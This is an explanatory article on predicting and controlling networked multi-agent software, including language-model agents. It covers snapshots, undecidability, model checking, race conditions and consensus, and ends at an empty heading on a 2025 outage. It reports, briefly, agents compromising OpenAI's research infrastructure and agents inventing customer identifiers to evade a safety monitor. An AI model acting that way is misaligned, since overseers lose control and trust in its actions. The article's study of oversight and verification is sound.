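# Predicting and controlling software agents that act together over networks

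## Agents, runs and the questions of prediction and control

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another because they exchange messages or share resources, such as a database or a pool of machines. Trading programs on an exchange form such a system, as do language-model agents working on the same codebase. Many of these systems have no planned end and run for months while people add agents, remove others and connect new tools.

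People who build or depend on such systems want to know what anyone can predict about a system's behavior and how far people can direct, restrict or stop it. Computer scientists, control theorists and physicists have each worked on parts of both questions, but their terms only partly match, so a few exact definitions prevent much confusion.

### States, events and runs

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) models a network as a graph whose nodes are processes (running programs) and whose edges are one-way message channels. A message may take any finite time to arrive. An event is an indivisible step of one process that may change the process's state and may send or receive one message on one channel. The global state at a given moment consists of the state of every process and all messages in transit.

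Leaving out the messages gives impossible results. Chandy and Lamport describe two processes that pass a single token back and forth. An observer who records the sender's state just before it releases the token and the channel's state just after counts two tokens, while one who checks the channel before the release and the sender after it counts none.

A run is one complete history of a system, the sequence of its states and events from the start. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses treated a system as the set of all its possible runs, so any fact about the system, such as a limit on how long messages take, becomes a statement about that set. Their runs go on forever, and a halted system stays in its last state. Processors may join at different times, but they all come from a finite list fixed at the outset.

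Open-ended execution has no fixed end and no fixed set of inputs, and new messages, tools or agents may appear at any time. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (2017) allows for new agents by defining the global state over the agents "currently" in the system.

### Three agents and a queue

In a simple example, three agents, A, B and C, repeat the same cycle. Each agent takes the next job from a shared queue, reads whatever the job needs from a shared store, does the work and writes the result back. It may also add jobs to the queue. The queue and the store are programs too, but they are not agents because they only answer requests. The network has five processes, and it has twelve channels if each agent has one channel in each direction with the queue and with the store.

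Suppose the store holds a number x = 10 and two jobs are waiting. Agent A takes the job "add 5 to x" and agent B takes the job "double x". Each agent sends a read request and then a write request, so the store can handle the four requests in six different orders.

| What happens at the store | x when both jobs are done | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| A writes before B reads | 30 | 1 |
| B writes before A reads | 25 | 1 |
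| Both read 10, and B writes last | 20 | 2 |
| Both read 10, and A writes last | 15 | 2 |

The start and the jobs are the same in every row, and only the timing differs. A system is time-dependent when its outcome depends on when events happen as well as on which events happen. A system is repeatable when the same start and the same inputs give the same run. A time-dependent system is repeatable only if someone records the delays and counts them as inputs.

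Agent C checks x after A and B have finished and adds a new job to the queue if x is below 20. Only the value 15 triggers this, so a delay of a few milliseconds can determine whether the new job is created. That job may lead to others. Meanwhile, customers submit jobs that nobody had listed, and an administrator connects an agent D. Execution is then open-ended, and nobody can draw up a complete table of outcomes.

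### Which run, how often, and whether ever

Three kinds of prediction can be described in Halpern and Moses's terms, using the set of possible runs. Path prediction means saying in advance which run in the set will occur. Statistical prediction means putting probabilities on the set to say how often each kind of outcome will occur. Property prediction means saying that every run in the set will have, or lack, a stated feature.

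Path prediction fails for jobs A and B if the delays are unknown. If the six orders are equally likely, x ends at 15 or 20 with probability one third each, and at 25 or 30 with probability one sixth each. But the orders may not be equally likely. If B runs on a slower machine, 20 and 30 become more common, and if nobody has measured the machines, statistical prediction fails too. Every run still leaves x between 15 and 30, inclusive.

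A system can also have good statistics without having the corresponding property. If every finished job has an even chance of starting one more, a single job leads to an average of two jobs, counting itself, and the chance of a chain longer than ten is one in 1,024. Yet "the queue eventually empties" is not true of every possible run, because in one run each job starts another without end. That run has probability zero, so an engineer sizing a server can ignore it, but that may not be enough for an engineer who must rule the case out.

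A lone agent that follows fixed rules and receives no outside input is repeatable, so running a copy on a faster machine can show its path as many steps ahead as we choose to compute. We may still not know whether the agent ever runs out of jobs, because no general method answers that question for all programs. Logicians call this limit undecidability.

Open-ended execution also changes which properties are worth proving. The upper limit of 30 on x fails as soon as a customer sends a second doubling job, but the statement that no two agents ever hold the same job can remain true however many jobs and agents are added, because it depends on how the queue assigns jobs. The engineer still has to choose the right property to prove. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) gives the example of a delivery system required to deliver each parcel "eventually".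 This requirement is too weak because it permits any delay, and too strong because delivery may be impossible if a key bridge is closed.

### Steering, supervision and stopping

Controlling a system does not require predicting its path. Nobody can predict when someone will open a window, but a thermostat can still control the room's temperature by turning the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. On a cold day, the room returns to that range after each disturbance. This is an example of steering, which means bringing a system to a chosen state through inputs to some of its parts. Control theorists call a system controllable if it can be steered.

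An operator can control the queue in a similar way. Customers' jobs arrive at irregular times, and the agents clear them faster than they come in. The operator keeps a reserve of unimportant jobs and adds from it whenever fewer than ten are waiting, so the queue stays at about ten. The operator cannot predict which agent will take which job, cannot forbid the agents anything, and cannot end the work, because customers keep sending jobs. This controls the length of the queue but not the rest of the state. Full controllability would require inputs that could bring x to any chosen value.

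Supervision means blocking some events to prevent forbidden runs, while leaving other events free. Suppose the store refuses a write whenever x has changed since the writing agent last read it, and the agent must then read x again and redo the sum. This rule eliminates the outcomes 15 and 20 but doesn't affect whether 25 or 30 occurs. Control makes the outcome easier to predict here, because every run that completes both jobs now ends at one of those two values, though the path is as uncertain as before. The rule also doesn't make the agents do any work, so the system still complies if all three sit idle.

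Stopping the agents means bringing them all to a state in which they and their pending messages and jobs have no further effect. Cutting the power to A, B and C is not enough, because a write already in transit still reaches the store and the jobs still in the queue go to whichever agent connects next. Chandy and Lamport define termination as the condition in which processes send no messages and change no states. A master switch that also closes the queue and discards messages in transit would meet this standard, but whoever holds it may still be unable to steer x or forbid a single kind of write. The AI company OpenAI used a blunt switch in July 2026, when it temporarily shut down the container service on which it trained models. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), it did so after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

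### From distributed artificial intelligence to language models

These questions predate language models. By the early 2000s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, who divide a problem among many interacting programs, had settled on a description of multi-agent systems. Zambonelli and Parunak (2004) argued in *Towards a paradigm change in computer science and software engineering* that ordinary software was coming to fit this description. Components act in an environment that also acts on them. The system is open, meaning that components enter and leave without central management. Control is local because each component has its own thread of execution, and interaction is local because each component deals mostly with its neighbours. Zambonelli and Parunak observed that control systems for critical physical sites typically run forever, and expected engineers to repair such systems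 by adding and removing components while the rest keep working.

Zambonelli and Parunak argued that engineers cannot feasibly follow each autonomous component, so they should describe the whole system as a chemist describes a gas, by quantities like pressure and temperature. This means giving up path prediction for statistical prediction. They thought logical proof could work only for very small systems or small parts of large ones. That is too pessimistic for some properties. For example, a proof that a queue gives each job to only one agent need not get longer as the number of agents grows.

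They also addressed the objection that every part of a software system should be predictable and fully controllable because people rely on software for safety. They answered that such constraints waste computing power, may take more engineering than a system whose useful behaviour emerges from interaction, and can destroy the tolerance for change that an open system needs. They offered this as a judgement, with examples of promising designs but no measurements of the drawbacks of either approach.

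Eight years later, the trade-off between adaptability and predictability was still an outstanding problem, according to Winikoff. Winikoff reported that agents had diagnosed faults in the space shuttle and sequenced landings at Sydney airport, and that programmers had mature tools for building them, but that industry had largely stayed away. Industrial companies made up 7 of the 14 sponsors of the field's main conference in 2007 and none of the 14 in 2012. Winikoff named assurance, the grounds for confidence that a system will behave reasonably in all situations, as one of two issues holding back adoption.

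Large language models, which generate text and code, then provided a component that earlier agent builders had lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the new kind of agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. A model in a harness can take on a job that nobody foresaw. It can also respond differently when given the same job a second time, which is a source of variation in addition to the timing effects in the queue.

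*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) presents a formalism in which repeated runs of one task give a probability distribution over histories. A control policy may create agents, retire them, or grant and revoke their tools during a run. Each run has a budget and ends when the system returns a result. However, a store can carry material from one run into the next, and a long series of runs joined in this way comes close to a single open-ended run.

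The largest example with published figures comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous unsolved problems, and one group proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages, an average of eight or nine a second, which is too many for anyone to have read as they were sent, let alone approved.

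People still steered the effort. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising. They passed useful findings between groups and replaced the underlying model with a newer version partway through. They did not know where the work would lead. OpenAI says it was surprised that nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and this result led staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

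Ten thousand agents is far more than usual. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the several hundred mathematical results OpenAI released in October each came from one agent answering one prompt. The company's daily research falls between these two scales. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, OpenAI calculated, and a growing number of them ran four or more agents at once. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

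## What can be settled before an open-ended program runs

No program can read agents' code before an operator starts them and be right about what every agent will do. This result assumes that agents can run any program, including one they have just written, and that they have unlimited time and memory. It also assumes that the question is about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a certain file, rather than the wording of its code.

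### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a program ever stops when it starts on a particular input. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if the answer is no, G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can be right about every program. Alan Turing published this result in 1936.

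Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples of such questions: whether an agent uses only approved interfaces, and whether it stays within its refund limit.

The standard proof, which appears in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), turns any such question into a halting question. In the case of the refund limit, a program that does nothing forever stays within the limit, and some other program, q, breaks it. For any program M and input w, we can build an agent that first runs M on w in private and then, if M stops, behaves like q. This agent breaks the limit exactly when M stops on w, so a method that could decide whether any given agent breaks the limit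 would solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applied the halting argument to the question of whether an AI system will harm people.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considered a gatekeeper who may approve or reject programs only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the requirement is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but cannot confirm every compliant program, whatever checking rules are used. If the requirement is "every customer eventually gets an answer", no set of checking rules lets the gatekeeper confirm all the compliant programs or all the violators.

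One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

### Finite machines, restricted programs and time limits

No real machine has unlimited memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, so if it runs for more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Watching it for that long therefore reveals everything the program will ever do. But even 38 bytes of memory, enough for about half a line of text, allow more than 10<sup>91</sup> states. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some programs, and about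 as much memory as the programs it checks.

If each of n agents has s possible states, the group has s<sup>n</sup> joint states. Three agents with ten states each have 1,000 joint states, and twenty have 10<sup>20</sup>. For the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, recording only whether each agent is busy or idle allows 2<sup>10,000</sup> combinations, a number with 3,011 digits. Messages in transit add more states. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and it is why knowing that a system has finitely many states helps so little in practice.

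Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting which programs they accept. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an AI system's architecture should guarantee that it always halts, so that nobody has to establish this afterwards. Similarly, the Linux operating system loads small extension programs only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe.

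Any verifier that never approves an unsafe program must also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this for a crude rule that approves only systems containing no forbidden action. Among all possible systems with three states, the rule approved 71.9% of the safe ones, and among those with five states, only 47.3%. Better rules reject fewer safe programs. In a language-model agent, the harness around the model may be a simple program that engineers can check, but an agent with access to a code interpreter can write any program, so the restriction has to cover that code as well.

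Many practical questions concern only a program's next hour or next thousand steps. The operator can always answer these by running the program for that long in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of its surroundings. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this. The proof uses a program that gets the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched its code for the forbidden instruction.

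Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Half of those did so within their first six steps, and a 128-step test caught them all. The worst case matters most when the program's author knows the checker and wants to get past it.

### Irreducible systems with predictable features

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued more broadly in the 1980s, and later in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many systems with simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their state after t steps with much less work than carrying out all t steps. The main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its neighbours. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits establishes something similar for specially built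 programs. For most of the systems Wolfram had in mind, irreducibility is a conjecture, since an undiscovered shortcut may exist.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied in 2004 that even an irreducible system may have coarse features that are easy to predict. One example is the cellular automaton rule 146. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Most starting rows produce patterns that look random. But we can predict a coarse feature if we group the cells into blocks of three, call a block full when it contains three 1s, and check only every third step. A block will be full at the next check exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. A stretch of 101 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end per check and disappears at the 51st, which we can work out without running the automaton.

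Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified descriptions of this kind for many cellular automata, including one that can carry out any computation. So undecidability at the level of single cells does not rule out forecasts at a larger scale. But the block description of rule 146 leaves out everything that happens in blocks that are not full. Similarly, a forecast of a group's average load would not reveal whether a single agent will delete a single file.

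### Programs that receive messages as they run

Turing's argument concerns programs that receive all their input at the start, whereas the agents in the queue example receive messages while they run. In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that this is a difference in kind. For example, the result of an operation on a bank account depends on deposits and withdrawals that the account's program cannot predict or control. Wegner concluded that no algorithm can express the behaviour of something like an airline reservation system.

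Other computer scientists rejected this. The blog Computational Complexity (2006) conceded that Turing's original machine does not model interaction, but said that it does not model multiple processors or random choices either, and can simulate all three. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, disputed a later version of the claim by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students, found fault with all of Wegner's arguments but said there was a good idea behind them.

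The critics are right about computing power, because an ordinary program can compute the same replies if it is given a list of every message that reached the queue and when it arrived. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this method to show that Rice's theorem covers interactive agents, treating the task and all random choices as the input and the history of the interaction as the output. But nobody can write the list before the customers have sent their messages. Wegner's examples are about this missing information, which matters for verification because a proof about an open system has to cover every list of messages that might arrive.

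### Model checking the queue

These proofs concern two kinds of property. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as two agents holding the same job. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every job getting finished. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because "every parcel arrives within three days" fails at a definite moment. A deadline addresses Winikoff's complaint that "eventually" permits any delay, but it doesn't solve the problem of the closed bridge.

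Model checking automatically proves or refutes such properties for a finite system. A program builds a graph of every state the system can reach and every step between states, then searches it. In *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph and to the length of the property.

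In the queue example, x starts at 10, agent A has to add 5 to it, and agent B has to double it. A state consists of the value of x and whether each agent has yet to read x, has read a certain value, or has written. The system can reach 14 states. "x never exceeds 30" is true in all of them. "x is at least 20 when both jobs are done" is false, and the model checker returns a counterexample: A reads 10, B reads 10, B writes 20, A writes 15. If the store refuses writes based on an outdated reading, only 12 states remain and the second property holds.

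To refute a liveness property, the model checker looks for a loop. Suppose A has an endless supply of jobs that alternately add 5 to x and subtract 5. B reads 10, A changes x to 15, and the store refuses B's write. B reads 15, A changes x back to 10, and the store refuses B again. The system is then back where it started and can repeat this loop forever, so "B's job eventually gets finished" is false even though nothing forbidden happens. Guaranteeing every agent regular turns would not help, since B already gets a turn in every round. The designer has to change the rule, for instance by reserving x for any agent whose write the store has refused three times.

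### An unknown number of agents

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) write in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that state explosion often makes model checking infeasible for more than a few agents. In an open-ended system the number of agents is not fixed, so a useful proof has to hold for any number of them. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no general method can decide whether a property holds at every size, even if the system is finite at each one.

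*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the usual proof that it can be undecidable whether a property holds for every number of processes. The proof starts from a machine with two counters, a simple device for which the halting problem is already undecidable. One process acts as the machine's control unit, and n others together store the values of the counters, up to n. These n + 1 processes can imitate n steps of the machine. The control unit therefore never reaches its final state, however many processes there are, if and only if the machine never halts. Each process has limited memory, but an unlimited number of processes provides the unlimited memory that the halting argument needs.

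Some restricted systems can be checked for every size at once. Bloem and colleagues collected results for identical processes, each with a fixed, finite set of states.

| How the processes interact | Safety for any number of processes | Liveness for any number of processes |
|---|---|---|
| They pass a token without data around a ring | A method exists | A method exists |
| Any two can synchronise directly | A method exists | A method exists |
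| One can broadcast to all the others at once | A method exists | No general method |

The method for rings relies on a cutoff, a size beyond which no new kinds of error appear. When processes pass around a token that carries no data, the cutoff is between two and five processes, depending on the property being checked but not on what the processes do. If agents took turns writing by passing such a token around a ring, checking rings of up to five agents would show whether the property also holds in rings of thousands. If the token also carried a value, there would be no general method. Processes that can wait until some other process is in a certain state also have a cutoff, which is two more than the number of states per process. For processes with ten states, it is therefore enough to check groups of up to twelve.

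Networks of agents fit these conditions poorly. The survey by Bloem and colleagues explicitly assumes that processes synchronise instantly, without messages waiting in buffers. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) discusses methods that let agents join and leave while the system is running, but each new agent must belong to a type already described in the model. If an administrator connects a new language-model agent with new tools, that assumption fails and the proof no longer applies.

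### Verifying language-model agents

Researchers have nevertheless applied these methods to agents built on neural networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that questions about runs of unlimited length are undecidable in general for groups of neural agents with memory. It also gives procedures that can settle some of these questions by examining finite paths.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) is the closest match to the queue example. In Khan's model, each agent reads from a shared store, spends seconds or minutes generating text, and then writes to the store. A model checker found four kinds of error, including writes that rely on outdated readings, in systems with just two agents, at most two stored values and at most four operations. In tests with real language models, outdated readings caused errors in 1%, 35% and 100%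 of sessions in three workloads, though Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to give extreme results. Locking the store prevented the errors but multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with one model and up to 2.3 with another. Khan's proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, which is not true of most deployed agents.

There are few results for longer tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks may take hundreds. One tool in the review checks a workflow of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it checked broke a rule about human approval. But the tool needs the whole workflow in advance, and most agents plan as they go.

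A proof is also useful only if the property it proves was written down correctly. In one test that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning tasks from English into a formal language. The translations were grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. Newer models may do better. A verifier given a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan even if the verifier itself works correctly.

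Another study in the review shows that enforcing safety does not ensure liveness. It used two small open-weight models in simulated customer service. A monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They invented customer identifiers to get around the blocks, but the monitor stopped those attempts too, and the tasks remained unfinished. Nobody has repeated this experiment, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its figures as very low.

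Language models can also help with verification. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), agents propose properties and a conventional model checker tests them on runs of limited length. This found confirmed defects in software that had already been heavily tested with other tools. It reduces the work of writing specifications, though someone still has to judge whether the proposed properties are the ones that matter. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to check that agents' workflows are consistent. Across five language models, workflows that passed did 11.94% better on average than those that failed. Passing is therefore a useful sign of quality, but the proofs depend on explicit assumptions that a model can violate when it runs.

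### Testing by sampling

Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to judge an autonomous system as a whole. For AI components whose workings nobody can explain, they think only statistical testing is possible.

If the runs are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000 this is about 5%, so 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. In one of Khan's experiments, 120 sessions without a failure gave a limit of 2.5%. To get below one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs. Even 0.1% may be too high for a busy system, since agents that handle 10,000 jobs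 a day would fail about ten times a day at that rate.

Test runs are hard to keep independent when agents share resources. If all the runs use the same data store, one corrupted entry can affect hundreds of them, and 3,000 runs may then provide no more information than a few dozen independent ones. Running a deterministic program 3,000 times with the same inputs provides no more information than running it once.

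The limit also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. On fast machines, A and B may never read x at the same time, and the error that leaves x at 15 may become common only after someone moves A to a slower machine. Short tests also don't reveal what happens after six months of operation. One of Pérez-Acle's programs squares one whole number after another and opens the safe when a square reaches a million, at step 1,001, so 3,000 tests of 1,000 steps each would all end before the safe opened.

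## Timing and the order of events

When two agents read the same data, neither can tell which read it first, because each has only its own clock and the messages it has received. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about one part in a million, so two of them can drift apart by 0.17 seconds a day. Engineers can synchronise clocks over the network, but the messages used to do this take an uncertain time to arrive, so some error remains. Any message an agent receives describes the sender as it was when the message was sent, and the sender may have changed since.

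### Happened-before

Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines an order of events that doesn't depend on a clock. Event *a* happened before event *b* if both occur in the same process and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if a perfect clock would put them a minute apart. Event *a* can affect event *b* only if *a* happened before *b* in this sense.

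Suppose the agents in the queue example can also message each other directly. A sends the store a request to set x to 15, then sends B a message that x is ready. B then requests x from the store. A's request happened before B's, but if A's request is slow, the store may receive B's first and reply with the old value, 10. Lamport used the same three messages, with a scheduler in place of the store, to show that a scheduler that serves requests as they arrive may not serve them in the order they were made.

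Lamport's remedy was the logical clock. Each process keeps a counter, increases it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message first moves its counter past the attached number. In the example, A's request carries the number 1 and its message to B carries 2. B receives that message at 3 and sends its own request with the number 4. Sorting by number puts the two requests in the right order, but the store must hold request 4 until it has received messages from every agent showing that no request with a lower number is still on its way. If one agent stops sending messages, the whole system can halt. Lamport acknowledged this problem and observed that without physical time, there is no way to tell a failed process from a paused one.

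Logical clocks also don't account for messages sent outside the system. If someone gives agent A a task and then phones a colleague, who gives agent B a related task, the second request may get the lower number. To prevent this, the caller could pass on the first request's number over the phone, or engineers could use physical clocks accurate enough to order the two requests.

### Race conditions

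A system has a race condition if its events can occur in more than one order and only some of those orders give a correct result. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents and steps. Two agents with two steps each can interleave in 4!/(2!)<sup>2</sup> = 6 ways, which are the six orders in which the store could handle the requests from A and B. Three agents with four steps each can interleave in 12!/(4!)<sup>3</sup> = 34,650 ways, and a fourth such agent makes it 63,063,000. Many of these orders have the same result, because swapping two neighbouring steps that involve different data doesn't affect it. Even so, an exhaustive check of *S-Bus* (2026), a program that coordinates agents' access to shared data, covered 20,763,484 states for three agents.

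Sometimes only one order of events causes a failure. Suppose B is offline, one job is waiting in the queue, and C has to close the queue when all the work is done. C checks whether A is busy, then whether any jobs are waiting, and closes the queue if both answers are no. Meanwhile, A takes the job and, after finishing it, adds a follow-up job to the queue.

| Order of the four steps | What C learns | Result |
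|---|---|---|
| C asks A, C asks the queue, A takes the job, A adds the follow-up | A is idle, one job is waiting | The queue stays open |
| C asks A, A takes the job, C asks the queue, A adds the follow-up | A is idle, no job is waiting | **C closes the queue while A is working** |
| C asks A, A takes the job, A adds the follow-up, C asks the queue | A is idle, one job is waiting | The queue stays open |
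| A takes the job, C asks A, then the other two steps in either order | A is busy | The queue stays open (two orders) |
| A takes the job, A adds the follow-up, C asks A, C asks the queue | A is idle, one job is waiting | The queue stays open |

One order in six fails, but the share of runs that fail depends on how much time passes between C's two questions. Suppose A takes the job at a random moment in the ten seconds after C's first question and then works for a minute. If C asks its second question after two milliseconds, the chance of failure is one in 5,000. If C is a language-model agent that needs five seconds to compose the question, the chance is one in two.

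Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this delay makes races a central problem for language-model agents, because other agents can change the shared data several times while one is generating text. They think that many failures attributed to poor coordination are really races. For example, one agent sends out a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Yang and colleagues also cite a coding system in which a team of agents scored 63.3% when each agent worked on its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they shared one copy. A lone agent scored 57.2%, so the team outperformed it only when its members had separate copies. Races also occur in deployed software. Khan reproduced one that silently discards an update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

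*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a race between two agents on a working cluster of machines. Agent A had to find every service that was running a faulty version of its software and restore the right version. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of these services. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, so the copy was not on its list. B read the service's version before A had repaired it, so B gave the copy the faulty version. A then repaired everything on its list, and both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. The store's rule against outdated writes would not have prevented this, because A and B changed different items.

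Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have done the same. That may go too far. A's final check listed the trial copy, but A dismissed it as outside its task, and a more careful agent might have looked at the version.

In ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues built to provoke such conflicts, agents without coordination reached a correct result in 13% of trials. Locking shared items prevented most errors but saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after the other. The agents often deadlocked, each waiting for an item the other had locked. Restarting an agent after a conflict was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. With the best method, an agent received a notice when something it had read had changed, and was left to repair the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast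 as running the agents in turn, though in five of 100 trials an agent wrongly decided that a change didn't matter.

### Agreement when a process may stop

To avoid races, agents often need to agree on something, such as which of them holds a lock. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that agents cannot always guarantee agreement. In their model, two or more deterministic processes each start with a 0 or a 1. All processes that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. Every message arrives exactly once, but may take any finite time and arrive out of order. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another has stopped. Every protocol that meets these conditions has a run in which at most one process stops, all messages to the other processes arrive, and no process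 ever decides.

A state is bivalent if both decisions are still possible. The proof first shows that some starting state is bivalent. Suppose that the starting values always fixed the decision. We could then take a start that leads to 0 and change one process's value at a time until we reach a start that leads to 1. At some point, changing the value of a single process p would change the decision. But p might stop before it does anything, and the other processes would then have to decide without knowing its value, so they would make the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

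The second part shows that from a bivalent state, any waiting message can arrive at some point without settling the decision. Otherwise, there would be two states, one step apart, where the message's arrival would lead to a decision of 0 from one and 1 from the other. If one process took that step and another received the message, the two events could occur in either order with the same result, so the decisions could not differ. If the same process did both, it might stop, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether the step had occurred. Both cases lead to a contradiction. We can therefore deliver every message and keep giving every process turns forever without reaching a decision. No process stops in this run, but the protocol still fails because it has to allow for the possibility that one might stop.

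The theorem concerns liveness, the guarantee that processes eventually decide. A protocol can still guarantee the safety property that no two processes decide differently. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show that agreement is impossible in practice, and pointed to two ways around it. One is to use randomness. Processes that cannot agree toss coins until enough of them match. They could still run forever without deciding, but the probability of this is zero.

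Agents can also reach agreement by relying on assumptions about timing. Widely used protocols such as Paxos and Raft set time limits and replace a leader that has not responded. They never produce conflicting decisions, however slow the network is, and they reach a decision once messages arrive quickly enough for long enough. Time limits are harder to choose for language-model agents, because an agent silent for five minutes may have crashed or may be writing a long answer. If the other agents continue without it, it may later act on a plan they have replaced.

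### Snapshots of a running system

C closed the queue too early because it combined A's state from before A took the job with the queue's state from afterwards. Chandy and Lamport gave an algorithm that prevents this without pausing the system, provided each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent. One process records its own state and sends a special message, a marker, on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else. Every other process does the same when it first receives a marker. Each process also records the messages in transit on each incoming channel, which are those that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before that channel's marker.

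C can no longer miss the job. If A records itself as idle and then requests the job, its marker reaches the queue before its request does, so the queue records the job as still waiting. If A requests the job before recording its state, the snapshot shows the job in the queue, in transit or with A.

However, the recorded state may never have existed. Suppose A finishes a job at noon and B finishes an unrelated job a second later. If A records its state just before noon and B records after finishing, the snapshot shows B's job done and A's unfinished, which was never the case. But the two events are concurrent, so they could have occurred in the opposite order, and neither agent could have detected the difference. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could always have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end.

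An observer can therefore rely on a snapshot for stable properties, which remain true once they become true. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the recording ends. If it shows none, there was no deadlock when the recording began, though one may have formed since. The observer cannot conclude from a snapshot that A and B were ever idle at the same time, because that condition can stop being true. Even "all the work is done" is not stable while the queue is open, since a customer may send another job.

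### The Amazon DynamoDB outage of October 2025

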